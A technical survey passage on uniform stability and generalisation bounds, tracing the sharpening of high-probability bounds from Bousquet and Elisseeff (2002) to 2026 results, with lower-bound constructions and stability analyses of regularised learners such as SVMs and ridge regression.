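$$\Pr\big(F(S)-\mathbb{E}F(S)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2}\right) .$$

Hoeffding's inequality is the special case of McDiarmid's inequality in which F is an average. McDiarmid's inequality also applies when F is more complicated, as the generalisation gap of a learning algorithm generally is, provided no single example has much influence on F.

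Uniform stability supplies the constants cᵢ. Suppose z′ᵢ replaces zᵢ in the sample. The loss changes by at most γ at every point, so the risk changes by at most γ. The empirical risk is an average over n points, of which n − 1 belong to both samples. The loss at each of these changes by at most γ, and together they contribute at most γ to the change in the average. The remaining term changes from the loss of A(S) at zᵢ to the loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) at z′ᵢ. These are different predictors at different points, so stability doesn't help, but both losses lie between 0 and M and the term has weight 1/n. The gap therefore changes by at most

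$$c=2\gamma+\frac{M}{n} .$$

With all n constants equal to c, the probability in McDiarmid's inequality is at most exp(−2ε²/(nc²)). Setting this to δ gives ε = c√(n ln(1/δ)/2), and the expected gap is at most γ by the renaming identity. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R\le R_{\mathrm{emp}}+\gamma+(2n\gamma+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff state their main theorem in terms of removal:

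$$R\le R_{\mathrm{emp}}+2\beta+(4n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Substituting γ = 2β into the first bound produces the second, so the constants differ only because of the conversion γ ≤ 2β. When γ is smaller than 2β, the replacement form is tighter. For an algorithm that predicts the average of its training targets, with targets between 0 and 1 and absolute error as the loss, γ and β are both 1/n. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the replacement form bounds the generalisation gap by 0.037 and the removal form by 0.061.

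The bound now depends on the failure probability δ through the factor √ln(1/δ). Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% increases this factor by about 50%, whereas the corresponding factor under Chebyshev's inequality grows sevenfold. Comparing 100 algorithms instead of one increases √ln(1/δ) by about 60%. Feldman and Vondrák cite tuning an algorithm's settings by training error as a practical case where high-probability bounds are needed.

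### Training error and leave-one-out error under uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a companion bound for the leave-one-out error:

$$R\le R_{\mathrm{loo}}+\beta+(4n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Its proof contains a small error. The leave-one-out predictors train on n − 1 examples, so the β inside the brackets should be the stability at that sample size, which is normally slightly larger. If β is proportional to 1/n, the correction multiplies it by n/(n − 1). Elisseeff and colleagues keep the n − 1 value in their version for randomised algorithms.

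Bousquet and Elisseeff call the similarity of the two bounds "striking". It has a simple cause. Leave-one-out error and training error are averages over the same n points, and at each point uniform stability keeps the two losses within β of each other. Therefore, on every sample,

$$|R_{\mathrm{loo}}-R_{\mathrm{emp}}|\le\beta .$$

If β = 1/n and n = 10,000, the training error and the leave-one-out error never differ by more than 0.0001, so there is little reason to train the 10,000 extra predictors that the leave-one-out error requires. Uniform stability therefore nearly removes the usual difference between the training error, which is optimistic, and the leave-one-out error, which is nearly unbiased.

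The inequality is also a quick test for instability. If an algorithm fits its training data exactly and its leave-one-out error is 30%, then β is at least 0.3, and no bound based on uniform stability can explain its performance.

Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that there is no hope of good bounds for algorithms that only minimise empirical risk, because their training error is too optimistic. This warning is fair for rich function classes but too broad in general. For example, predicting the average of the training targets minimises empirical risk over the constant functions under squared loss, and its uniform stability is of order 1/n when the targets are bounded.

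McDiarmid's inequality also needs its limits to hold for every sample. Kutin and Niyogi relaxed this for functions with values between −M and M. In the form that Rakhlin and colleagues give, replacing an example may change F by more than c on a fraction δ′ of samples, and the inequality becomes

$$\Pr\big(|F-\mathbb{E}F|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8nc^2}\right)+\frac{2Mn\delta'}{c} .$$

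The last term is small only if bad samples are extremely rare. With the majority rule, unless the sample is near a tie, replacing one flip does not change the prediction and changes the gap by at most 1/n, so c = 1/n and the last term is 2n²δ′. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time, the probability of a near tie falls exponentially with n, so the last term goes to zero and the bound is useful, but for a fair coin that probability falls only as 1/√n, so the last term grows with n and the bound is useless.

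### Where a factor of √n goes

The strength of the exponential bound depends heavily on γ. The table gives upper limits on the gap for n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05. The Chebyshev column uses the bound on the average squared gap, with γ as an upper limit on its stability term.

| γ | Limit on the expected gap | 95% limit from Chebyshev | 95% limit from McDiarmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
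| 1/n = 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.084 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1/√n = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 2.5 |

When γ = 0, the algorithm's losses don't depend on the training sample, and McDiarmid's bound reduces to Hoeffding's for a fixed predictor. When γ = 1/n, the bound is three times as large but still useful. It exceeds 1 once γ passes about 0.004, so it is uninformative at γ = 1/√n, even though the expected gap there is at most 0.01. The supposedly cruder Chebyshev bound is tighter at that value of γ. If the algorithm is also an ERM, Markov's inequality gives an even tighter bound of 0.30.

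This explains why Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm "stable" only when its β falls in proportion to 1/n, a rate that some forms of regularised learning attain. With γ = a/n for a constant a, the bound is a/n + (2a + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which shrinks at the same 1/√n rate as sampling error. If γ falls more slowly than 1/n, a term of order γ√n dominates the bound.

The factor √n enters when McDiarmid's inequality combines the effects of the n examples. Each example can change the gap by up to 2γ + M/n, and n independent changes of size c typically add up to about c√n, as in a random walk. This gives a total of about 2γ√n + M/√n, where M/√n is the sampling error that even a fixed predictor has. The stability term, 2γ√n, is 2 when γ = 0.01 and n = 10,000.

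The exponential form of the inequality is not to blame. The Efron–Stein inequality concerns only the variance of F, but it too works from the effect of each replacement:

$$\mathrm{Var}(F)\le\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big(F(S)-F(S^{(i)})\big)^2 .$$

With changes of at most 0.0201, it limits the variance of the gap to 2.02, which is uninformative because the gap lies between −1 and 1. Calculating the average squared gap directly gives 0.03, because that calculation uses the fact that F is the difference between a risk and an empirical risk. McDiarmid's inequality uses only F's sensitivity to each example.

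In particular, the derivation adds γ for the change in risk to γ for the change in empirical risk, as if one always rose when the other fell. In fact they often move together. Suppose that every target is 0, each input carries a fair coin flip, and the algorithm predicts the same number for all inputs:

$$h(S)=\frac12+\frac{\text{heads}-\text{tails}}{2\sqrt n},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Replacing one example moves h by at most 1/√n, so γ = 1/√n under absolute error. The random flips really do accumulate, and h varies widely from sample to sample. But the loss equals h at every point, inside the sample or outside it, so risk and empirical risk are always equal. The gap is exactly zero on every sample, while McDiarmid's bound remains 2.5.

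This loss matters for algorithms used in practice. Feldman and Vondrák note that regularised ERM and gradient descent on standard convex problems reach their lowest expected risk when γ is of order 1/√n, where the 2002 bound becomes vacuous. Their proof uses the structure that McDiarmid's inequality does not use, and replaces the factor √n with logarithmic factors.

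## How far the gap of a stable algorithm can stray

The expected gap of a uniformly stable algorithm is at most γ, but the 2002 bound for a single sample contains a term of order γ√n. This left open whether a stable algorithm can have gaps far above γ on a noticeable share of samples. Papers published between 2018 and 2026 showed that the bound was too loose, and that a guarantee with probability 1 − δ needs only a factor of ln(1/δ) in place of √n.

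### Contributions that barely move together

Multiplied by n, the gap is a sum over the training examples of R(A(S)) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ). These terms are awkward to handle because A(S) has trained on zᵢ. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, work instead with the contributions

$$g_i=\mathbb{E}_{z_i'}\big[R(A(S^{(i)}))-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)\big],$$

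in which a fresh draw has taken the place of zᵢ during training. Exchanging A(S) for A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) changes the risk by at most γ and the loss at zᵢ by at most γ, so the average of the n contributions is always within 2γ of the gap.

Each contribution gᵢ averages to zero over the draw of zᵢ, whatever the other examples are, because the predictor A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) does not depend on zᵢ. Replacing any other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ, because the risk and the loss each change by at most γ.

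Together these properties make any two contributions nearly uncorrelated. Write gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ for gᵢ with a fresh draw in place of zⱼ, and gⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ for gⱼ with a fresh draw in place of zᵢ. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,g_ig_j=\mathbb{E}\big(g_i-g_i^{(j)}\big)\big(g_j-g_j^{(i)}\big).$$

To see why, multiply out the right-hand side. Besides gᵢgⱼ there are three other products, and each has mean zero. In gᵢgⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾, for example, the second factor doesn't depend on zᵢ, and the first averages to zero over zᵢ. Both brackets are at most 2γ in size, so

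$$|\mathbb{E}\,g_ig_j|\le 4\gamma^2 .$$

The square of the average contribution contains n(n − 1) such products and n squares, and each square is at most M². Adding the 2γ from the exchange of predictors gives

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(R-R_{\mathrm{emp}})^2}\;\le\;2\gamma+\sqrt{4\gamma^2+\frac{M^2}{n}} .$$

*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) was the first to bound the average squared gap at this order, γ² + M²/n. Earlier bounds had Mγ in place of γ². For n = 10,000, M = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound falls from 0.03 to 0.0018. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the gap to 0.19 with 95% probability, compared with 2.5 from the 2002 bound.

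Bousquet and colleagues use the same contributions to show where the 2002 argument is weak. Apart from a piece that depends on zᵢ alone, each gᵢ is a function of the n − 1 other examples, and changing any one of them can move it by up to 2γ. By McDiarmid's inequality, this function typically varies by about γ√n. The 2002 argument in effect adds the sizes of n such variations and divides by n, which gives γ√n again. This would be correct if all the contributions were the same random variable. If they are uncorrelated, their sum is only about √n times the size of one variation, so the average is of order γ.

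### From √n to a logarithm

The second moment controls the gap at moderate confidence, but Chebyshev's inequality still makes the bound grow as 1/√δ. Feldman and Vondrák also proved a tail bound in 2018 that depends on δ only through √ln(1/δ). Up to a constant factor, it is

$$|R-R_{\mathrm{emp}}|\lesssim\sqrt{M\gamma\ln(1/\delta)}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Their method comes from differential privacy. The proof considers about 1/δ independent samples instead of one. If the gap exceeded some level with probability δ, the largest of these 1/δ gaps would often exceed it, so it is enough to bound the expected largest gap. Always choosing the sample with the largest gap would be too sensitive to single examples, so the proof makes an ε-differentially private random choice that favours samples with large gaps. Privacy keeps the expected gap of the chosen sample below about Mε + γ, and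 that gap falls short of the largest by about (γ + M/n)ln(1/δ)/ε. Choosing ε to balance these two terms gives the square root.

At γ = 1/√n, the 2018 bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), much slower than the 1/√n rate one would expect from the second moment. Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 paper came close to the faster rate, with a stability term of order γ log n · log(n/δ). Its proof alternates between two steps. The loss of a stable algorithm at any given point rarely differs from its average over samples by more than about γ√n, so the first step subtracts this average and clamps the result to that range. The second step holds part of the sample fixed, which leaves the same problem on a smaller dataset, where the clamp can be tighter. About log n rounds reduce the dataset to almost nothing. Bousquet and colleagues point out that clamping shifts the averages and changes the stability parameter, and that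 this adds an unnecessary logarithmic factor.

Their own proof avoids clamping by working with moments. For p ≥ 1, let ‖X‖ₚ = (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, |X| exceeds e‖X‖ₚ with probability at most e^(−p), so a bound on ‖X‖ₚ at p = ln(1/δ) is also a tail bound at probability δ. Bousquet and colleagues show that for p ≥ 2

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\Big\|_p\le 24\sqrt2\,p\,\gamma\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+4M\sqrt{\frac pn} ,$$

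which makes the stability term in the tail bound of order γ log n · ln(1/δ).

The proof groups the examples into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on up to the whole sample. With eight examples, it averages g₁ first over z₂, then over z₃ and z₄, and then over z₅ to z₈, which leaves a function of z₁ alone. By McDiarmid's inequality, a step that averages each contribution over m more examples changes it by about γ√(pm). Within a block of m neighbouring contributions, the changes are independent and have mean zero once we fix the examples outside the block. Their sum is therefore only about √(pm) times as large as a single change, or pmγ. There are n/m blocks, so each step contributes pnγ, whatever the value of m. The factor log n is the number of steps. The remaining functions of single examples are independent and add ordinary sampling error.

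### Removing the last logarithm

The second-moment bound contains no log n, so Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the higher moments needed it. In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2026), proved that they do not:

$$\|R-R_{\mathrm{emp}}\|_p\le 33\,p\,\gamma+M\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}\qquad(p\ge2).$$

They too set aside the part of gᵢ that depends on zᵢ alone. The remainder hᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ, and also over all the other examples when zᵢ is fixed. They first suppose that the examples are fair coin flips εᵢ = ±1. In that case hᵢ is εᵢ times a function of the other flips. Let aᵢ be that function divided by a suitable multiple of nγ. The main step is then to show that

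$$\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^n\big(1+\varepsilon_i a_i(\varepsilon)\big)$$

stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n.

This expectation equals the average number of fixed points of a random map. The map uses n thresholds uᵢ drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. It sends each sequence x of n signs to the sequence whose i-th sign is plus if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and minus otherwise. The probability that x maps to itself is the product of the n factors (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2, and summing this over all 2ⁿ sequences gives the expectation. If every aᵢ were constant, the map would send all sequences to the same one, which would be the only fixed point. Stability makes the aᵢ nearly constant, because flipping one sign changes each of them by at most order 1/n. Two different sequences can then both be fixed points only if several thresholds fall into very short intervals, which is rare enough to keep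 the average number bounded. The argument handles all n examples at once instead of in steps, so it has no factor log n.

The proof extends the result to arbitrary data by drawing a second independent sample, pairing its examples with those of the first, and flipping a coin for each pair to choose one of its two examples. Given the pairs, only the coin flips are random.

In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen published a second proof in *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) that also covers vector-valued quantities such as gradients. It allows each training example its own stability constant and replaces γ with the root mean square of these constants. The bound's main sampling term depends on the variance of the learned predictor's loss instead of on M. For a loss between 0 and M, this variance is at most R(M − R), so it is below 0.01 when M = 1 and the risk R is 1%. For randomised algorithms that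 are stable only in mean square over their own random choices, the bound limits the root mean square of the gap over those choices.

The table lists the stability terms up to constant factors. The last column takes M = 1 and a fixed δ.

| Bound | Stability term | Size at γ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n ln(1/δ)) | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(Mγ ln(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) |
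| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log n · log(n/δ) | (log n)²/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ log n · ln(1/δ) | (log n)/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ ln(1/δ) | 1/√n |

The 2018 bound remained useful for a while because it has no log n factor. The new bound makes it redundant, apart from constants, because the gap can't exceed M. The smaller of M and γ ln(1/δ) is at most the square root of their product, which is the 2018 stability term.

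The constants are large, however. With γ = 1/√n, M = 1 and δ = 0.05 (so p = ln 20 ≈ 3), the August 2026 bound is about 275/√n. At n = 10,000 this is 2.75, slightly worse than the 2002 bound, and it falls below 1 only near n = 76,000. The 2002 bound stays above 2.4 however large n is. The 2019 bound of Bousquet and colleagues, with its explicit constants, falls below 1 only at about 52 million examples.

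At 95% confidence, the second-moment bound is much tighter than any of these. Combined with Chebyshev's inequality, it is about 19/√n, which falls below 1 at about 360 examples. The August bound is tighter only when δ is smaller than about 1 in 55,000, so in practice it helps only at very high confidence or when comparing a great many algorithms on the same data.

### Stable learners with large gaps

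In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) constructed uniformly stable algorithms whose gap is of order γ + M/√n with constant probability. At fixed confidence, therefore, no general upper bound can have a smaller order in either term. Their result left open how the gap must grow as δ shrinks.

Bousquet and colleagues found functions gᵢ of n coin flips that satisfy the two properties used in their proof and add up to MT + γ(T² − n), where T is the number of heads minus the number of tails. With probability δ, T is of order √(n ln(1/δ)), so the second term is of order nγ ln(1/δ), as in the upper bound. But these functions don't come from a learner with a bounded loss, whose contributions never exceed M. A single gᵢ can be as large as γ(n − 1), which is about √n when γ = 1/√n.

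*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains why capping the values doesn't repair this example. Suppose a learner adjusts its predictions by γT according to the sign of a coin flip in the input. With probability around δ, the adjustment is of order γ√(n ln(1/δ)) and the imbalance between heads and tails in the sample is of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). The gap is their product, γ ln(1/δ). But the adjustment reaches the cap M exactly when γ ln(1/δ) begins to exceed the ordinary sampling error, so the cap removes the part of the gap that would exceed that error.

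Dewasurendra's solution, also from August 2026, uses a much larger imbalance and a much smaller adjustment. Each input contains an enormous number of features, each an independent coin flip. The target is always 0 and the loss is the absolute error, so the loss equals the size of the prediction. Any given feature has an exponentially small chance of being positive in at least five-eighths of the training examples. With enough features, though, the chance that at least one is this lopsided can be far larger.

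When this happens, the learner lowers its prediction for inputs where that feature is positive and raises it where the feature is negative. The feature is mostly positive in the training data but evenly balanced in new data, so the training loss falls below the risk. The adjustment grows gradually with the feature's count, up to a maximum of order γ ln(1/δ). Replacing one example changes the loss at any point by at most γ. Since the imbalance is now a constant fraction of the sample, a small adjustment can create a gap of order γ ln(1/δ) without exceeding the range of the loss.

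The full learner has groups of features with different ceilings, so the same learner attains the bound at every confidence level down to δ = e^(−cn), for some constant c. It also memorises some random signs from its training examples, which produces a gap of order γ at ordinary confidence. The sampling error comes from a further coin flip, which the learner treats the same way for every sample.

Nobody would use such a learner. It bases its predictions on accidental patterns in features that have nothing to do with the target. With 4,096 training examples, its first group alone would contain about 10⁵⁵ features. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's November paper gives a more economical construction, in which the features are only independent in pairs and there are at most 2ⁿ possible inputs. It works for every n and every δ ≤ 1/e, and with probability at least δ its gap is at least

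$$\frac{1}{256}\min\Big\{M,\;\gamma\ln(1/\delta)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big\} .$$

The paper places no limit on the computation that this learner may need.

The expression without the factor 1/256 therefore gives the correct order for the worst case. Its constants are still very uncertain, since the coefficient of γ ln(1/δ) in the August upper bound is about 23,000 times the coefficient in this lower bound.

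A common way to bound the gap is to prove that an algorithm is γ-stable and then apply a general theorem. Dewasurendra concludes that no general theorem that uses only γ and M can avoid the term γ ln(1/δ). A better guarantee for a particular algorithm has to use something else about it, such as the curvature of its loss or its stability on the data at hand. Some algorithms, such as the coin-flip predictor described earlier, do much better than the worst case.

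### A smaller gap for regularised learning

The new bounds make the most difference for algorithms whose γ is much larger than 1/n, such as regularised regression with a weak penalty. This method minimises the average training loss plus λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ measures the size of the predictor. Suppose the loss is absolute error, the targets lie between 0 and 1, and |f(x)| never exceeds ‖f‖. Bousquet and Elisseeff's analysis gives γ ≤ 1/(λn). The predictor's size is at most 1/√λ, since otherwise the zero function would do better, so the loss is at most 1 + 1/√λ.

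With these values the 2002 bound is of order 1/(λ√n). The August 2026 bound has a stability term of order 1/(λn) and a sampling term of order 1/√(λn). The sampling term is larger whenever λ exceeds 1/n, so the gap is of order 1/√(λn). This settles whether a gap of that order is possible, which Bousquet and Elisseeff left open in their discussion. If λ = 1/√n, the 2002 bound doesn't shrink as n grows, while the 2026 bound falls as n^(−1/4). For a million examples, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two bounds are 0.26 and 0.10 respectively, including constants.

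### Excess risk can fall faster than the gap

Even a predictor fixed in advance has a gap of order M/√n, so no stability argument can improve on that rate for the gap in general. Excess risk can shrink faster. As before, f̂ is ERM's predictor and f* the best in the class. Since f̂ has the lower empirical risk,

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le\big[R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\big]-\big[R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\hat f)-R_{\mathrm{emp}}(f^*)\big].$$

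The right-hand side is the generalisation gap for the difference between the two losses. A sample that happens to be easy lowers both empirical risks, and this effect cancels in the difference. The remaining sampling error depends on how much the difference in loss varies across examples, which may be very little if f̂ is close to f*.

The Bernstein condition makes this precise. It requires a constant B such that, for every f in the class,

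$$\mathrm{Var}_z\big(\ell(f,z)-\ell(f^*,z)\big)\le B\,\big(R(f)-R(f^*)\big).$$

If several predictors share the lowest risk, f* may be whichever of them suits f. Write r for the excess risk. The variance form of the stability bound then gives, up to constants,

$$r\le\gamma\ln(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\frac{B\,r\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{M\ln(1/\delta)}{n} .$$

Because r also appears under the square root, a small excess risk implies a small sampling error. Solving for r gives

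$$r\lesssim\Big(\gamma+\frac{M+B}{n}\Big)\ln(1/\delta) .$$

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved this bound in 2021 with an extra factor of log n on γ, in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor in November 2026. For an algorithm that only approximately minimises the empirical risk, the bound also includes the amount by which its empirical risk exceeds the minimum. If γ is of order 1/n, so is the excess risk.

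The condition can require a large B when two classifiers have nearly equal risk but err on different inputs, which noisy labels make possible. Suppose the best classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs and another is wrong on a separate 20.1%. Their losses differ on 40.1% of inputs, so the variance of the difference is about 0.4, but the excess risk is only 0.001. B must then be at least 400. With 10,000 examples, the fast rate B/n is 0.04, which is worse than the ordinary 1/√n rate of 0.01.

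Convex problems with enough curvature avoid this difficulty. Suppose the predictor is a weight vector w, moving w by a distance d changes the loss by at most Gd, and the loss is λ-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as (λ/2)d². If w is at distance d from the best weights, its excess risk is at least (λ/2)d², while the variance of the difference in loss is at most G²d². The Bernstein condition therefore holds with B = 2G²/λ. ERM also has γ of order G²/(λn) in this setting.

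Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2009 that the expected excess risk is then of order G²/(λn). Because excess risk is never negative, Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but is larger by a factor of 1/δ. For δ = 0.001 that factor is 1,000, whereas ln(1/δ) is about 7. It remained open whether a factor of ln(1/δ) would be enough without further assumptions on the loss. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy showed that it is, up to an extra factor of log n, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's November bound, of order G² ln(1/δ)/(λn), removes the log n.

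The result also covers convex losses with no curvature of their own, provided that the algorithm adds a penalty λ‖w‖². The penalised loss is strongly convex, so we can apply the bound to it and then move the penalty to the other side. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights ŵ that minimise the penalised empirical risk satisfy, for every w and some constant C,

$$R(\hat w)\le R(w)+\lambda\|w\|^2+C\,\frac{G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n} .$$

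Increasing λ reduces the last term, which comes from stability and sampling, but increases the price of competing with large weights.

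## Regularisation: what a penalty buys and what it costs

The bounds on the generalisation gap take γ as given. For regularised learning, γ is at most of order 1/(λn), where λ is the weight of the penalty. A heavier penalty therefore makes the algorithm more stable, but the predictor fits the data less closely.

### Measuring the size of a function

Bishop's penalty applied to the ten coefficients of a polynomial. Kernel methods use the same idea with much richer families of functions. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and each predictor is a weighted sum of similarities to certain points, or a limit of such sums:

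$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,k(x_j,x),\qquad \|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

Mathematicians call this family a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its useful property is that f(x) equals the inner product of f with the function k(x, ·). If k(x, x) never exceeds κ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|f(x)|\le\kappa\|f\| .$$

Two functions that are close in norm therefore make similar predictions at every input. For linear predictors w·x, the norm is the length of w and κ is the length of the longest input. For the Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, κ = 1. This kernel's function space has infinite dimension and can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so capacity bounds for the whole space are useless. The stability argument depends on κ but not on the dimension, so it still applies.

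### How far one example can move the minimiser

The algorithm returns the function f that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\ell(f,z_j)+\lambda\|f\|^2 .$$

Suppose the loss is convex in the prediction, and that changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most σ times that amount. Bousquet and Elisseeff compare f with the function g that minimises the same expression without the term for zᵢ. Let Δ = g − f. They then move f a fraction t of the way towards g, and g the same fraction towards f.

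Since f and g are minimisers, neither move can lower the corresponding objective. On the n − 1 examples that the objectives share, convexity implies that the two moves together cannot raise the total loss. Adding these inequalities removes the shared examples and leaves only the loss at zᵢ:

$$\lambda\big(\|f\|^2-\|f+t\Delta\|^2+\|g\|^2-\|g-t\Delta\|^2\big)\le\frac1n\big(\ell(f+t\Delta,z_i)-\ell(f,z_i)\big)\le\frac{t\sigma}{n}|\Delta(x_i)| .$$

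Multiplying out the squared norms turns the left-hand side into 2λt(1 − t)‖Δ‖². Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives

$$2\lambda\|\Delta\|^2\le\frac{\sigma}{n}|\Delta(x_i)|\le\frac{\sigma\kappa}{n}\|\Delta\| ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\Delta\|\le\frac{\sigma\kappa}{2\lambda n} .$$

The distance between the two functions is limited because the penalty grows with its square, while the influence of one example grows only in proportion to it. No prediction changes by more than κ‖Δ‖, and no loss by more than σκ‖Δ‖, so

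$$\beta\le\frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n} .$$

The constant depends on a convention. After removing zᵢ, Bousquet and Elisseeff still divide the remaining losses by n, not by n − 1, which amounts to raising λ slightly. If λ stays fixed, β can be twice as large. This doesn't affect replacement. The samples S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ lead to the same function g when their i-th example is dropped, so both predictors are within σκ/(2λn) of g, and

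$$\gamma\le\frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{\lambda n} .$$

This bound is attainable. Suppose all inputs are identical with κ = 1, the labels are ±1, and the loss is max(0, 1 − yf(x)). For λ ≥ 1/2, the minimiser predicts the average label divided by 2λ. Flipping one label changes the average by 2/n and the prediction by exactly 1/(λn).

### Support vector machines

The loss in this example is the hinge loss, which support vector machines use for classification. Its slope is at most 1, so replacing an example changes the output at any input by at most κ²/(λn). With the margin loss for ρ = 1, which never exceeds 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem gives

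$$R\le R_{\mathrm{emp}}^{\rho=1}+\frac{\kappa^2}{\lambda n}+\Big(1+\frac{2\kappa^2}{\lambda}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The table compares this with the 2018 second-moment bound, combined with Chebyshev's inequality, for κ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| λ | Limit on the gap, 2002 bound | Limit on the gap, second-moment bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.055 |
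| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.19 |

The small values in the first row come with a large margin loss. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the norm of the solution is at most κ/(2λ). For λ = 1, every output therefore lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the margin loss is at least one half on every example, even if every predicted label is right.

For regression, support vector machines use the absolute error but ignore errors smaller than a chosen tolerance. The slope of this loss is again at most 1, so the stability bound is the same, but the largest possible loss now depends on λ. For targets between 0 and 1, comparing the solution with the zero function shows that its norm is at most 1/√λ, as before, so predictions can be as large as κ/√λ. Bousquet and Elisseeff take this as the limit on the loss, but the loss can exceed it by the size of the target. Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009)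 include the missing term in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*.

These results apply to support vector machines without the constant b that standard versions add to every output and don't penalise. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their analysis could include b. A small example shows that uniform stability fails when b is included without a penalty. Suppose all inputs are identical and n is odd. The best solution sets f to zero, with b = 1 if most labels are positive and b = −1 if most are negative. If the majority is larger by only one example, replacing a majority example with one of the opposite label moves every output by 2, however large n is. Penalising b² along with ‖f‖² restores the theorem, with κ² + 1 in place of κ².

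### Squared loss needs bounded predictions

Regularised least squares, also called ridge regression, needs more care because the slope of the squared loss grows with the error. For targets between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the slope by σ = 2 and obtain β ≤ 2κ²/(λn). This slope bound holds only if the predictions also lie between 0 and 1. When they define their condition on the loss, they note that the squared loss satisfies it only if the predictions are bounded, but the penalty alone guarantees only |f(x)| ≤ κ/√λ. Using that limit multiplies the bound on β by (1 + κ/√λ)², which is 121 for κ = 1 and λ = 0.01.

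The bound can fail without the assumption. Suppose the model is a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, with inputs between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.01. If every training example has input 0.1 and target 1, the fitted slope is 5, so the prediction at x = 1 is 5. Including one example with input 1 and target 0 lowers the slope by about 250/n, which changes the squared loss at that example by about 2,500/n. The stated bound is only 200/n. Clipping predictions to between 0 and 1 after training removes only one of the two factors of 1 + κ/√λ, because the training itself still involves large errors.

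### Which penalties work

For a general convex penalty N in place of ‖f‖², the same limit t → 0 produces two Bregman divergences. The divergence d_N(g, f) is the height of N at g above its tangent at f, and Bousquet and Elisseeff's inequality becomes

$$d_N(f,g)+d_N(g,f)\le\frac{\sigma}{\lambda n}|\Delta(x_i)| .$$

For the squared norm, each divergence is ‖Δ‖². A penalty with too little curvature has small divergences even when f and g are far apart, so the inequality bounds Δ only weakly.

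Wibisono and colleagues measure the curvature of a penalty N by comparing its values at two solutions a and b with its value halfway between them. If N(a) + N(b) − 2N((a + b)/2) is at least C‖a − b‖^ξ for some C > 0 and ξ > 1, the algorithm's uniform stability is of order n^(−1/(ξ−1)) for fixed λ. For the squared norm, ξ = 2 and the rate is 1/n. They also obtain 1/n when the penalty is the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values, for 1 < p ≤ 2, and for the elastic net, which adds the weights' absolute values to their squares. They needed ξ < 3 for the 2002 bound to shrink as n grows. The newer bounds don't multiply the stability term by √n, so they shrink for any ξ > 1.

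Their result does not extend to p = 1, the lasso penalty, which sets many weights exactly to zero and has no curvature along many directions. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) cites a 2011 result by Xu and colleagues that no algorithm constrained to be sparse can be stable in the worst case. If two features are nearly identical in the training data, a sparse method tends to keep one and drop the other, and changing a single training example can change which one it keeps. The features may still differ at a new input, so this choice can affect the prediction there. The elastic net avoids this because its squared part makes the penalty smaller when the two features share the weight.

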